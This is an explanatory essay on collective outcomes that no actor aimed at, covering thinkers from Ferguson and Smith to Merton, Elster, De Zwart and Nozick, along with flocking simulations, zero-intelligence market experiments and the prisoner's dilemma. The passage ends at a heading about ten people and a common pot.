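# Collective Outcomes That No Deliberate Actor Aimed At

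## What makes an outcome one that nobody aimed at?

Groups of people regularly produce results that none of their members aimed at. Traffic jams, market prices, languages and some wars come about this way. The people involved act on purpose and often plan carefully, but each person's plans concern their own affairs, and the overall result is a by-product. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have written about such results since the eighteenth century, under names such as the invisible hand, spontaneous order and unintended consequences.

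Every driver stuck in a traffic jam on a bridge into a city is a planner, meaning an actor that has a goal, predicts the consequences of its options (including how others will respond) and chooses accordingly. The drivers checked the time, and perhaps a live traffic map, and chose a departure time and a route that would get them to work by nine. Thousands of them reasoned the same way and reached the bridge at the same time. Their journeys alone made the jam, though nobody organised it or wanted it. A flock of starlings also forms a pattern that no bird aims at, but the birds do it without planning.

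### Goal, foresight and preference

Three questions about the jam are easy to confuse: whether it was anyone's goal, whether anyone foresaw it, and whether anyone preferred it to the alternatives. An outcome is unintended if it was no actor's goal, even if somebody foresaw it, and unforeseen if nobody predicted it. A jam behind a sudden crash is both. The jam that forms at the same bridge every weekday is also unintended, but regular commuters foresee it.

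Preference is harder to judge, because it depends on what the outcome is compared with. A driver who joins the queue every morning evidently prefers that to quitting the job or getting up at five, but would much prefer a morning on which half of the other drivers had left earlier. Only the drivers together can bring about that morning. The fact that commuters keep driving into traffic therefore shows that they prefer it to the alternatives each of them has alone, not that they want the traffic.

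People often foresee outcomes they don't want. A doctor who prescribes a drug expects side effects but does not want them. Official statistics for China in 2010 showed 118 boys born for every 100 girls. Households wanted a son and the one-child policy left them one chance, while the government wanted slower population growth. Nobody aimed at a shortage of women, but officials had foreseen it, according to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* (2008). The book reports that the state had rural cadres teach that daughters were worth as much as sons, and that it barred scholars from studying the sex ratio.

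An older Chinese case, which the political theorist Jon Elster has used, differs only in foresight. Poor families in traditional China sometimes killed infant girls, and a generation later bandit gangs drew recruits from the surplus of unmarried men. The families probably did not foresee this.

Welcome results can also be unintended. Language is the usual example of one that nobody foresaw, since its first speakers were presumably each trying to get a particular message across. Others are foreseen. A household that puts a lamp over its front door knows that the light will fall on the pavement and is glad that it helps passers-by see, but would have put the lamp up even without that benefit.

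Some outcomes are hard to classify as intended or unintended. *Invisible-hand explanations* (Tieffenbach, 2013) discusses La Fontaine's fable of a father who tells his lazy sons that there is treasure in the field. They dig up the whole field, find nothing, and grow rich on the harvest from the well-turned soil. The sons aimed at wealth and got it, but not in the way they had planned. Tieffenbach finds the same structure in Marx's account of mercantilism, the doctrine that a nation grows rich by amassing gold. The doctrine was wrong, but the colonies and trade that governments pursued because of it did bring wealth. Whether such a result counts as intended depends on whether the goal must include how it is reached.

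### How the idea developed

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson gave the classic statement of this idea in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767). He wrote that nations stumble upon their institutions, which come from "human action, but not the execution of any human design". The first man to claim a field and promise it to his heirs did not realize he was laying the foundation of civil law, and the first to follow a leader did not realize he was setting an example of permanent subordination, which the greedy and the arrogant would exploit. The unplanned results Ferguson described were therefore partly good and partly bad. The economist F. A. Hayek later shortened Ferguson's phrase into the title of an essay, where it stood for beneficial outcomes, according to *Ferguson and the Unintended Emergence of Social Order* (2014).

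Adam Smith's examples of unintended outcomes were beneficial ones. *Invisible Hand Explanations* (Aydinonat, 1999) quotes the two passages in which he used the metaphor of the invisible hand. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), the rich care only for their own comfort, but they employ thousands to provide it, and so share out the necessaries of life almost as an equal division of the land would have done. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), an investor keeps capital at home for security and puts it where it yields most, which raises the nation's income, "an end which was no part of his intention". Smith added that the investor generally does not know how much he is promoting the public interest. Much later confusion comes from treating these claims about intention and knowledge as a single claim.

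Another century passed before anyone worked through a case in detail. Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school of economics, asked how institutions that serve the common good can arise without a common will to create them (Menger 1883, translated in *The turmoiled emergence of methodological individualism*). He was thinking mainly of money. Under barter, a smith with armour to sell who wants fish must find a fisherman who wants armour. Some goods, such as cattle among nomads, have many more takers than armour does. A shrewd smith therefore accepts cattle he has no use for, because he can exchange them for fish sooner. This helps him even if nobody else does it. Others notice his success and copy him. Each new person who accepts cattle makes them easier to trade, and accepting them becomes a habit, until everyone accepts one or a few goods that are durable and easy to transport and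 divide. Nobody needs to consider the public interest at any point. Menger wrote of money in 1871 that "No one invented it", in a passage that *Legacy of Menger's Theory of Social Institutions* (2019) reproduces.

In September 1890, Friedrich Engels described a version of the idea that involves more conflict, in the letter known as *Engels to J. Bloch*. Menger's traders get what they want and money arises as a side effect, whereas the people in Engels's letter obstruct one another. Everyone else frustrates what each individual wills, and the result is "something which no one willed". Engels compared this to a body pulled by forces in many directions, which moves along their resultant, possibly in a direction that none of them was pulling. But he warned against concluding that the separate wills count for nothing, since each contributes to the resultant. This matters for responsibility, because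 a state's policy may have helped to cause a war that no state willed.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton turned the subject into a research programme with his 1936 paper "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He gave five reasons why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. The first two are ignorance and error, such as assuming that what worked last time will work again. The third, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting an immediate result so badly that one does not consider other consequences. The fourth is basic values, which can have the same effect when people feel bound to act in a certain way whatever follows. The last is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that changes behaviour and so falsifies itself. Merton's example was Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers, which helped to spread the labour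 unions that then checked that misery.

Elster added a mechanism specific to groups. In *Logic and Society* (1978), he borrowed the term "counterfinality" from Jean-Paul Sartre for what happens when each member of a group acts on a belief about the others that could be true for any one of them but cannot be true for all. In Sartre's example, Chinese peasants cleared trees to gain farmland. Any one of them could have done so safely, but together they stripped the hills, and floods washed the land away. A driver who turns into a side street because it is empty makes the same mistake if everyone behind does the same. Elster's *Unintended Consequences* (2012) places Hegel's "cunning of Reason" and Marx's remarks on people's alienation from their own actions in the same lineage as Ferguson and Smith.

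Merton's five sources and Elster's counterfinality all involve some failure to see ahead. They explain the driver in the side street, but not the commuter who drives onto the bridge knowing exactly what it will be like.

The political scientist Frank de Zwart has argued that the vocabulary helped to hide such cases. In 1936 Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences and used the word "unintended" only once, in passing. In his much-cited later book, *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he treated the two words as synonyms. By then he wanted to explain customs by their "latent functions", which they serve without anyone intending it, as when the Hopi rain dance strengthens the group's identity. For that purpose, what mattered was that nobody intended the effect. Functionalism of this kind went out of fashion, but writers kept treating the words as synonyms. De Zwart found 110,000 Google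 Scholar hits for "unintended consequences" and 15,100 for "unanticipated consequences", and most writers who used "unintended consequences" implied that nobody had seen the result coming.

De Zwart objects that this hides the outcomes that people foresaw and let happen, which he calls "permitted outcomes". Better information might help a government that did not foresee an outcome, but if it did foresee it, we need to ask why it went ahead and who should answer for that. His best example is the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the decisions, found that civilian and military specialists had told the presidents in striking detail what to expect, although many Americans believed that the presidents had stumbled into the war gradually, hopeful at each step. The presidents went on because the alternatives looked worse in the short run. De Zwart notes that confusing unintended outcomes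 with unforeseen ones suits almost everybody, since analysts look clever for discovering what officials supposedly missed, and officials escape blame. Moral philosophers have kept the distinction clearer. The principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, permits people to cause some foreseen harms that it would forbid them to aim at.

The argument is convincing for governments and other organisations, whose business includes forecasting. But De Zwart is too quick to treat lack of anticipation as more or less a given when many people act separately, since commuters act separately and still expect the traffic jam.

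### Invisible hands and hidden hands

The philosopher Robert Nozick coined the phrase "invisible-hand explanation" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for an explanation of how something that looks designed came about without anyone intending it. His own example was the state. People buy protection from competing firms, one firm comes to dominate, and the result is at least a rudimentary state that nobody need have set out to found. Nozick's *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1994) describes two processes that can produce such outcomes. One is a filter, which removes whatever does not fit a pattern, so that only what fits remains. Natural selection is the best-known filter. The other is an equilibrium process, in which each part adjusts to its surroundings and so changes the surroundings of its neighbours, which adjust in turn, until the many small adjustments add up to a pattern.

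*Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (1987) reports that Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who gave the idea its first full philosophical treatment in 1978, distinguished an "aggregate" form of explanation from a "functional-evolutionary" one. An aggregate explanation, such as Menger's story about cattle, shows how an institution came about or could have. A functional-evolutionary explanation shows why an institution is still there, for example by explaining why societies with money outlast societies without it. *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1997) traces the conservative use of the invisible hand against liberals and social planners to a failure to keep the two models apart. The fact that nobody designed a custom is no evidence that it has passed a test of usefulness, and people may do better to change it on purpose. Nozick himself insisted that the notion of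 the invisible hand is descriptive.

A good explanation must identify the actors, what each of them wanted, and the steps that led from those aims to the overall result. Each step must be one that the actors would take without directing the whole. Menger harshly criticized scholars who called an institution "organic" or "primordial" and thought they had explained it. Even a complete chain of steps shows only that the outcome could have happened that way. Menger granted that legislation had sometimes created money, in new colonies for example, and the anthropologist David Graeber, in *Debt* (2011), denied that barter societies ever preceded money. If Graeber is right, the example of the smith and his cattle is soundly reasoned but describes something that did not happen.

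Nozick called the opposite kind of explanation a hidden-hand explanation. It takes events that look accidental or unrelated and shows that somebody arranged them. Conspiracy theories are the extreme form. Some hidden-hand explanations are true (cartels do fix prices), but people assume design too readily. *Invisible Hand Explanations of Society* (1982), published in Literature of Liberty, opens with a remark by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi that wherever we see a good arrangement, we instinctively assume that someone intended it. Ferguson had already applied the point to Romulus and Lycurgus, the legendary founders of Rome and Sparta, who he thought probably got the credit for practices their peoples already followed.

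One way to tell the two apart is to look for a coordinator. Sternberg, in a 2021 essay for the economics website Econlib, defines spontaneous order by the absence of any coordinating agent. By that definition, a committee's decision is not spontaneous, because the members followed an agreed procedure to reach it, though it may still be unintended if it is a compromise that no member wanted. A coordinator usually leaves traces, such as meetings, instructions, or penalties for people who don't comply. Another test is whether the remaining people, pursuing what they are known to have wanted, would have produced the same outcome without the alleged designer. If so, the designer made no difference, even if he existed and was pleased with the result.

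Whether anyone aims at an outcome can change over time. Nozick sketched how a ruling class might form without anyone planning it. Wealthy parents want their children to do well and send them to the same schools. The children marry one another, hire people whose manners they find easy, and start organisations to discuss public questions that concern them. Nobody has aimed at a ruling class, but once it exists, its members may notice and defend it deliberately. An invisible-hand explanation then accounts for the class's origin but not its survival. Similarly, markets in the West grew bit by bit without a plan, but reformers elsewhere have since set them up on purpose.

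On the standard account, which Tieffenbach attributes to Ullmann-Margalit among others, an outcome counts as the work of an invisible hand only if the actors do not have it in mind at all. Critics have replied that this confines the theory to societies of fools, since the link between what people do and what results is often obvious. Nozick's explanation of how a state arises has drawn the opposite objection. Its dominant firm seeks a monopoly on authorising force, and Gerald Gaus objected that this is so close to aiming at a state that the explanation loses its point.

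Tieffenbach drops the requirement that people be blind to the outcome. If they foresee it but the prospect does not move them, their foresight plays no part in producing it, and the explanation works just as well. This seems right, and it allows the commuters to count. She would also allow people to act for the sake of the outcome, as long as each acts alone. The philosopher John Searle had imagined business-school graduates who each pursue profit because they have learned that selfishness is the best way to help humanity. They do not act jointly, and Tieffenbach is willing to call this a case of the invisible hand. But each graduate aims to help humanity, so that result, if it comes, is one that people aimed at.

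### A few terms from game theory

To explain the foreseen jam, we can use game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, drive to work over the same narrow bridge, and each can leave at 7:30 or 8:00. Both would rather sleep until the later time, but if they leave together, they delay each other. The numbers below are payoffs, which measure how well an outcome serves an actor's own goal, whatever that goal is. Higher numbers are better.

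| | B leaves at 7:30 | B leaves at 8:00 |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves at 7:30** | A 3, B 3 | A 7, B 10 |
| **A leaves at 8:00** | A 10, B 7 | A 4, B 4 |

A best reply is the option that serves an actor's goal best, given what the others do. If B leaves at 8:00, A's best reply is 7:30, which gives A 7 rather than 4. If B leaves at 7:30, A's best reply is 8:00, which gives A 10 rather than 3. The same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of choices in which each actor's choice is a best reply to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. This game has two Nash equilibria. In each, one neighbour leaves at 7:30 and the other at 8:00.

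An outcome is Pareto-worse than another available one if the other is better for at least one actor and worse for none. The term is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If both neighbours leave at 8:00, each gets 4, which is Pareto-worse than either equilibrium, where one gets 7 and the other 10. Neither equilibrium is Pareto-worse than the other, because A is better off in one and B in the other, so this comparison can't be used to decide who ought to get up early.

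An externality is a harm or benefit that an action brings to someone other than the actor. If B is leaving at 8:00 and A switches from 7:30 to 8:00, B's payoff drops from 10 to 4, but A's payoff does not include that loss. Menger's traders benefited one another, because each one who began to take cattle in payment made cattle a little more useful to all the others.

Suppose that A and B each expect the other to leave early. Each makes the best reply to that expectation and sets out at 8:00, and they meet at the bridge. This is a small-scale case of Elster's counterfinality, since "the other one will be out of my way" could have been true for either of them but not for both. The result is unintended, unforeseen and Pareto-worse than what they could have had. But it is not an equilibrium, because a neighbour who knows that the other will set out at 8:00 again has a reason to choose a different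 time.

A traffic queue of thousands of drivers can settle at a length where no one gains by leaving at a different time or taking a different road. It then comes back every morning even though everybody expects it, because each driver is already making a best reply to the others. An equilibrium can even be Pareto-worse than another available outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no one would gain by changing alone, so a change that would help everyone if they all made it together may never happen.

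## How does a group of planners differ from a flock?

A flock of starlings can also hold a steady pattern, but no starling works out a best reply. To a first approximation, each bird is a reflexive agent, which responds to what it perceives nearby by following a fixed rule, with no goal for the group and no forecast of what others will do. The collective behavior of such agents is easiest to see in computer simulations, because the programmer knows every rule they follow.

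### How fixed rules make a flock

In the 1980s, the computer animator Craig Reynolds wanted to show flocks on screen without drawing the path of every bird. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, describes the solution, which was to write a program for one simulated bird (a "boid"), make many copies and let them interact. Each boid follows three rules, in this order of priority:

1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
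2. Match their speed and heading.
3. Stay close to them.

Each rule produces a request to accelerate in some direction. A boid's acceleration is limited, so the program applies the requests in order of priority until it reaches the limit. A boid about to hit something therefore briefly stops steering to stay close to the others.

Each boid responds only to nearby boids, and the flock depends on this. In an earlier version, every boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, so when the flock was scattered they all rushed to the middle at once. When boids respond only to their neighbours, a boid at the edge turns inwards because its neighbours are on one side, while a boid in the interior has neighbours all round and hardly turns. The flock can also split to pass an obstacle, because a boid that still has close neighbours does not react when the rest turn away.

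Reynolds wrote that natural flocks give a "strong impression of intentional, centralized control". Many viewers immediately recognised his simulated groups as flocks, though no boid, or simulated bird, has any information about the flock's overall shape. Boids that start too close together burst apart, then settle at a distance that balances staying close with avoiding collisions. Reynolds called the steady motion that follows a "relaxation solution" to the constraints in the rules.

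In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, managed with a single rule. Their particles all move at the same constant speed. At each time step, every particle takes the average direction of all the particles within a radius r, itself included, and adds a random error:

θ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

Here θ is the particle's heading, the angle brackets stand for the average over the neighbourhood, and Δθ is a random number between −η/2 and η/2, where η is the noise. A particle heading at 0° with two neighbours at 30° and 60° turns to 30° plus Δθ. It then moves one step forward and repeats the calculation with the neighbours it has there.

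To measure how far the particles agree, the physicists used an order parameter, which is the length of the sum of all the velocities divided by the greatest length it could have:

vₐ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N v)

N is the number of particles and v is their common speed. The value of vₐ is 1 if all the particles move the same way and close to 0 if their headings are random. It is also 0 if half of them move north and half move south, so a low value does not always mean disorder.

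With a lot of noise, the particles wander. With little noise and few particles, small groups form and head off in different directions. With little noise and a high density, all the particles end up moving in the same direction, although the rule favours no direction. It takes a surprisingly high level of noise to prevent this alignment. At a density where each particle has on average just over one other within reach, Vicsek and colleagues put the critical value for a very large system at about 2.9 radians, which means random errors of up to 83° either way.

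Physicists have since disagreed about whether the change is sudden. Vicsek and colleagues reported that the order parameter rises from zero without a jump. *Onset of collective and cohesive motion* reports that there is always a jump, even in this simplest model, while *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) supports the original claim with simulations of up to 131,044 slow-moving particles. On either account, the particles line up even though none of them has a reason to.

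Before *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues, 2007), researchers knew little about the rule real birds follow. The team photographed starlings over Rome's Termini railway station and reconstructed the birds' three-dimensional positions in ten flocking events, with up to 2,600 birds in a flock. A bird's nearest neighbour was seldom directly in front of or behind it. This bias weakened for more distant neighbours and disappeared after about the sixth or seventh, which the team took to be the limit of a bird's interaction with others.

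Each starling responded to a roughly fixed number of neighbours, not to every bird within a fixed distance. The average gap between nearest neighbours ranged from 0.68 metres in the densest flock to 1.51 metres in the sparsest. If starlings used a fixed radius, as Vicsek's particles do, a bird that responded to ten others in the densest flock would respond to only one in the sparsest, but the number stayed roughly constant. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from the birds' positions and not from what they were watching, but it fits a flock's need to stay together under attack. When the team simulated a predator's attack, flocks with a fixed radius most often broke into five pieces, and flocks with a fixed number of neighbours most often stayed whole. Under the fixed-number rule, a bird driven away from the others still responds to its nearest neighbours, however far off, and turns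 back towards them.

### What changes when the members are planners

A reflexive agent keeps its rule whatever pattern results. For example, a programmer can keep boids away from obstacles by surrounding each obstacle with a field that pushes them back. A boid flying straight at such an obstacle slows down but does not turn, because the push comes from directly ahead. It will make the same mistake every time until a programmer replaces the rule with a better one, as Reynolds did.

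A planner revises its choice when the payoffs change, when somebody announces the pattern, or when somebody offers an agreement. Each of these can be used to test for planning.

Suppose the two neighbours with the narrow bridge have settled into an equilibrium, with one leaving at 7:30 and the other at 8:00. The bridge's owner then introduces an 8-point toll at 8:00. The late driver now gets 2 instead of 10, but could get 3 by joining the other at 7:30. So both leave at 7:30 and hold each other up. Each neighbour reacted sensibly to the toll, which a pair of boids would not have reacted to at all, and they still ended up in a jam.

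Announcing the pattern is a less reliable test. Two neighbours who were both about to leave at 8:00 would reconsider if somebody told them. But once they leave at different times, an announcement changes nothing, because each has already chosen the best time given when the other leaves. The same is true of commuters who hear about the usual queue on the radio and drive into it anyway. An observer might conclude that they drive by reflex, and would discover the mistake only by changing the cost of the journey.

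The neighbours could also agree to take turns at leaving early, which boids cannot do.

A flock and a daily traffic queue may look equally stable, but they persist for different reasons. The flock's motion persists because the boids' rule, applied to that motion, produces the same motion again. The queue persists because it is an equilibrium, in which no driver has a better option given what the others do. Drivers would switch if a better option appeared, but boids would not, because they follow their rule without comparing options.

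### Simulations that put goals into a flock

Many simulated agents fall between boids and commuters, because they have goals but little foresight. One family of models builds on an idea from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who suggested around 1970 that animals form herds for selfish reasons. As Zhou, Algar and Stemler (2024) explain in *A selfish herd with a target*, the animals do not know where a predator will appear, so each one's risk is proportional to the size of its "domain of danger", the area that is closer to it than to any other animal. An animal can shrink its domain by moving closer to others.

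Suppose four animals stand evenly spaced around a pond with a circumference of 100 metres, and a predator will surface at a random point on the edge and take the nearest one. Each animal's domain is 25 metres long, so each has a 25% chance of dying. One of them now moves to a point halfway between two of the others. Its domain shrinks to 12.5 metres and its risk halves. The risks of the other three become 18.75%, 31.25% and 37.5%. The total is still 100%, because the predator takes one animal wherever they stand. The move therefore raises the others' combined risk by as much as it lowers the mover's, which is an externality, and the others now have the same reason to move. A crowd forms even though no animal aimed to create one, and the group is no safer.

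In earlier models of the selfish herd, the animals ended up in a tight cluster and stopped moving. In Zhou and colleagues' model, each of 100 agents aims for a domain of a particular size, not necessarily the smallest possible. At each step, an agent samples positions ahead of it, works out the domain it would have in each, and moves towards the best position. If none is better than its present position, it turns slightly on the spot. When the target is small, the agents still freeze into a cluster, because the better positions are all inside the cluster and other agents are in the way.

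The flock keeps moving when its agents are programmed to look for more room. Sometimes an empty space opens in the middle, and its edge offers almost exactly the amount of room they seek. Many of them head there at once and fill the space that attracted them. This is another case of Elster's counterfinality, since the move would have worked for any one agent if the others had stayed where they were. Some agents also leave the flock in pairs, and each limits the other's domain, which would otherwise be far too large.

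In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) gave the agents in a Vicsek flock a goal. Each of the 125 agents still tended to align with its neighbors, but it also steered to keep as much control as possible over its own future heading. They measured this control as "empowerment", the amount of information an agent's actions carry about what it will later sense. In an ordinary Vicsek flock, empowerment falls as the particles line up, because the group increasingly determines where each particle goes.

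The agents that could steer sorted themselves into two streams moving in opposite directions, although no agent had this as its goal. The order parameter stayed near 0 despite this organization, whereas it approached 1 in the ordinary flock.

A small change in the goal can reverse the pattern. Shah and colleagues compare their result with a 2019 study by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents had a similar-sounding goal. Each tried to keep open as many different future views of its surroundings as possible, and the agents stayed together and flew in the same direction. In another run, Shah and colleagues had 99 agents maximise the empowerment of one chosen agent. The 99 lined up, and the chosen agent flew against them.

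Giving agents more ability does not always help the group. *Emergence of intelligent collective motion in a group of agents with memory* (Raj M and Mahore, 2022) simulates two groups of 20 agents who meet head-on in a corridor. Each agent has a preferred speed and direction and a memory of how far it has recently fallen short of them, and it pushes harder to make up for the shortfall. When only two agents meet, more memory always gets them past each other sooner.

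In the crowd, a short memory made the jams worse. It gave the agents enough force to rearrange themselves as they met, and they tended to end up in rows with equal numbers pushing from each side, which took a long time to break up. A long memory magnified small differences between the agents' past delays, so that some moved while their neighbours hardly did. This left room to pass, and the crowd soon sorted itself into lanes. Raj M and Mahore see a parallel in India's dense traffic without lanes, where drivers who each adjust to their own advantage can trap one another.

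These studies show that goals change the pattern a group makes, but their agents are far from being planners. In the corridor, memory makes an agent push harder the longer it has been too slow, as cruise control does in a car. The agents in the selfish herd judge a position by where their neighbours are now, without predicting where they will go next. Shah and colleagues compute a Nash equilibrium, but only to measure how much control each agent has. When choosing how to steer, each agent assumes that the others will not steer at all. The two streams need not be an equilibrium in the sense that the commuters' queue is.

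### Markets without intelligence

Agents that do not plan may produce an outcome that looks planned. An efficient market is the best-studied case. Economists traditionally attributed this efficiency to traders' skill in pursuing profit. Gode and Sunder (1993) tested this explanation in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* by replacing the human traders in a market experiment with programs that named prices at random.

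*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the set-up, in which twelve traders were divided into buyers and sellers. Each buyer had a private value for every unit it could buy, and each seller a private cost for every unit it could sell. Traders called out prices, and a trade took place as soon as a buyer's bid met or exceeded a seller's offer. Economists call this a continuous double auction, and many stock exchanges use a version of it. The programs drew their prices at random from the whole numbers between 1 and 200. They had no memory and did not respond to the market. One version could call any of these prices, while the other could not call a price at which it would lose money.

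Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total gains divided by the largest total possible. If a buyer values a unit at 120 and a seller can supply it for 60, a trade between them produces a gain of 60, whatever the price. Markets of graduate business students and markets of programs that could not trade at a loss both came close to 99%, while markets of programs without that restriction reached about 90%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, and described the market as a partial substitute for individual rationality.

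Random traders do so well because nobody can trade at a loss, which means every trade produces some gain or at least does no harm. Buyers with high values can also bid more than the others, so the units tend to go to those who value them most. According to Ladley, Gary Becker made a similar discovery in 1962. In Becker's model, people bought less of a good when its price rose, even if they behaved irrationally.

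Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the ban on losses is not a rule of the market. A market can stop a buyer from spending money she does not have, but not from paying more than the good is worth to her, because only she knows what that is. To enforce the ban, the organisers would have to interrogate buyers about their values, search them for extra cash and confiscate it. In their view, the restriction describes a trader who refuses bad deals, which is already a kind of rationality.

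Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute Gode and Sunder's claim that prices settled down with random traders. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.5 with random traders and 1.7 with people. Gjerstad and Shachat report that it was also 1.7 with simulated traders that used past bids and offers to estimate which prices others would accept.

An auction rule that Gode and Sunder had treated as a simplification turned out to matter. After each trade, their market cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, which gave every remaining trader another random try. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, ran a similar market of 200 simulated traders with and without this rule. Average efficiency was 91% with the rule and 50% without it. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* adds that learning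 makes the market much more efficient when old bids stay in place, and slightly less efficient when each trade clears them, so a good rule can substitute for learning by traders.

Gjerstad and Shachat are right that the ban on losses is a property of the traders. But a program can obey it by comparing two numbers, without forecasting what others will do, so these traders are still close to reflexive agents. An efficient market is therefore weak evidence that anyone in it was planning. Steady prices are better evidence, because they appeared only with people or with programs that estimated how others would respond. Improvement with practice is another sign. Ladley notes that profits in the human markets moved slightly closer to their predicted equilibrium levels from one day to the next, and that this did not happen with random traders.

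Researchers still use models of random traders to study institutions. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, tested a model of random orders against London Stock Exchange data, reasoning that a market's institutions may sometimes constrain traders so much that their strategies matter little. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, contrasts this use of simple agents with the usual aim in artificial intelligence of making agents more intelligent.

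### Reflexes with a history

Evolution can also make a reflex look like a plan. Ballerini and colleagues argue that starlings track a fixed number of neighbours because stragglers are more likely to be eaten, and that birds whose rule kept the flock together therefore left more descendants. No bird needs to understand this. In Nozick's terms, natural selection filters the rules.

López-Incera, Ried and colleagues (2020), in *Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents*, watched a rule of this kind develop. Their agents live on a ring and can only keep going or turn round. They cannot see food, but they can see roughly how many neighbours are ahead of them and behind them, and which way most of those are heading. An agent receives a reward only when it reaches food, and each reward makes it more likely to repeat the responses that led there.

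When the food was far away, the agents learned to move in the same direction as their neighbours and formed tightly aligned swarms. When it was close, their paths were much more erratic. The researchers never rewarded alignment. Alignment probably helped because, without landmarks, moving with the others keeps an agent from turning back too early. López-Incera and colleagues say that calling this behaviour a "strategy" does not imply that the agents can plan. They add that one simulated learner can represent a species whose responses change over generations rather than within an individual's life.

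A reflex shaped by selection responds to payoffs, but slowly. To distinguish it from a plan, we have to change the payoffs faster than selection or trial and error can follow. If someone moved the food next to the swarm, for example, agents with fixed responses would keep marching in line, while a planner who learned of the move would turn around.

### How far is it a difference of degree?

Real animals and people do not divide neatly into the two types. Reynolds reports that a turn can sweep through a flock of birds three times as fast as their reaction times would seem to allow. The proposed explanation is that birds see the turn coming and time their own to match it, like dancers in a chorus line. If so, they forecast their neighbours' movements, though only for a fraction of a second. People also do a good deal by reflex. Reynolds suggested that the rules that keep boids from colliding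 apply equally well to cars on a freeway. A commuter may plan her departure carefully and then, once she is in the queue, brake and accelerate with the car in front out of habit. It therefore makes more sense to classify particular decisions as planned or unplanned than to classify the creatures that make them.

Most of the abilities that distinguish a planner vary by degree. An agent can compare three positions or three hundred, and can predict others a moment or a year ahead. The ability to make an agreement looks more like a difference in kind. A boid, a random trader or an agent in Shah and colleagues' flock can't make one because it has no way to receive a proposal. A message channel would be easy to add, but the agent would also have to compare the result of changing alone with the result of everyone changing together, as commuters can.

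## Why can each actor's best choice leave all of them worse off?

A choice that benefits each actor individually can hurt all of them when they all make it. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest game in which this happens.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) opens with two bank robbers in separate cells, to whom a prosecutor makes the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only convict them of possessing firearms, and they get token sentences. Each robber cares about his own freedom and hardly at all about the other's. In numbers:

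| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A confesses** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B stays silent, A gets 5 by confessing and 3 by staying silent. If B confesses, A gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. So confessing is A's best reply whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both confess and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by staying silent. Mutual confession is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and it is Pareto-worse than mutual silence.

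Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" (with the other robber, not the prosecutor) and confessing "defecting". A game is a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the exact numbers, if each player likes defecting alone best, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and cooperating alone least.

The cause is an externality. If B is silent, A gains 2 by confessing and B loses 3. If B confesses, A gains 1 by confessing too and B loses 4. In both cases B loses more than A gains, but A doesn't count the loss because it falls on B.

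Knowing the whole table does not help the robbers. Better information would have kept the two neighbours from meeting at the narrow bridge, because they had misjudged each other's plans, but the robbers have made no such mistake. A would confess whether he was certain that B would stay silent or certain that B would confess. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only his own payoffs to conclude that he should confess. If the robbers could talk, they would gladly agree to stay silent, but each would then do better by breaking the agreement.

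Seeing the full payoff table can even lead a willing cooperator to defect. Suppose B is loyal and values mutual silence at 6 instead of 3. B would then stay silent if A did. But B can see from A's payoffs that A will confess whatever B does, so B confesses too.

The outcome is worse for all the players, but it can suit people outside the game, such as the prosecutor, who wanted two convictions and got them. The players don't have to be selfish, since the payoffs can stand for any goal.

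Two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, are usually credited with discovering the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain it to psychologists. Flood and Dresher saw the game as a counterexample to the view that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games, and their colleagues did not defect every time. Nash replied that this was not evidence about how to play a single round. Repeated play does give players a reason to cooperate that a single round lacks.

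In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) doubted for a similar reason that true two-person dilemmas are common. The argument for defecting assumes that neither player's choice will affect the other's, now or later, and outside prisons this is seldom true of two people. He was unsure whether even the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union was a true dilemma. Each might research new weapons in secret, but each could see what the other built and deployed, and could respond. He thought the two-person game mattered mainly as a model for cases with many people, where no single choice is likely to change what most of the others do.

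### Ten people and a common pot

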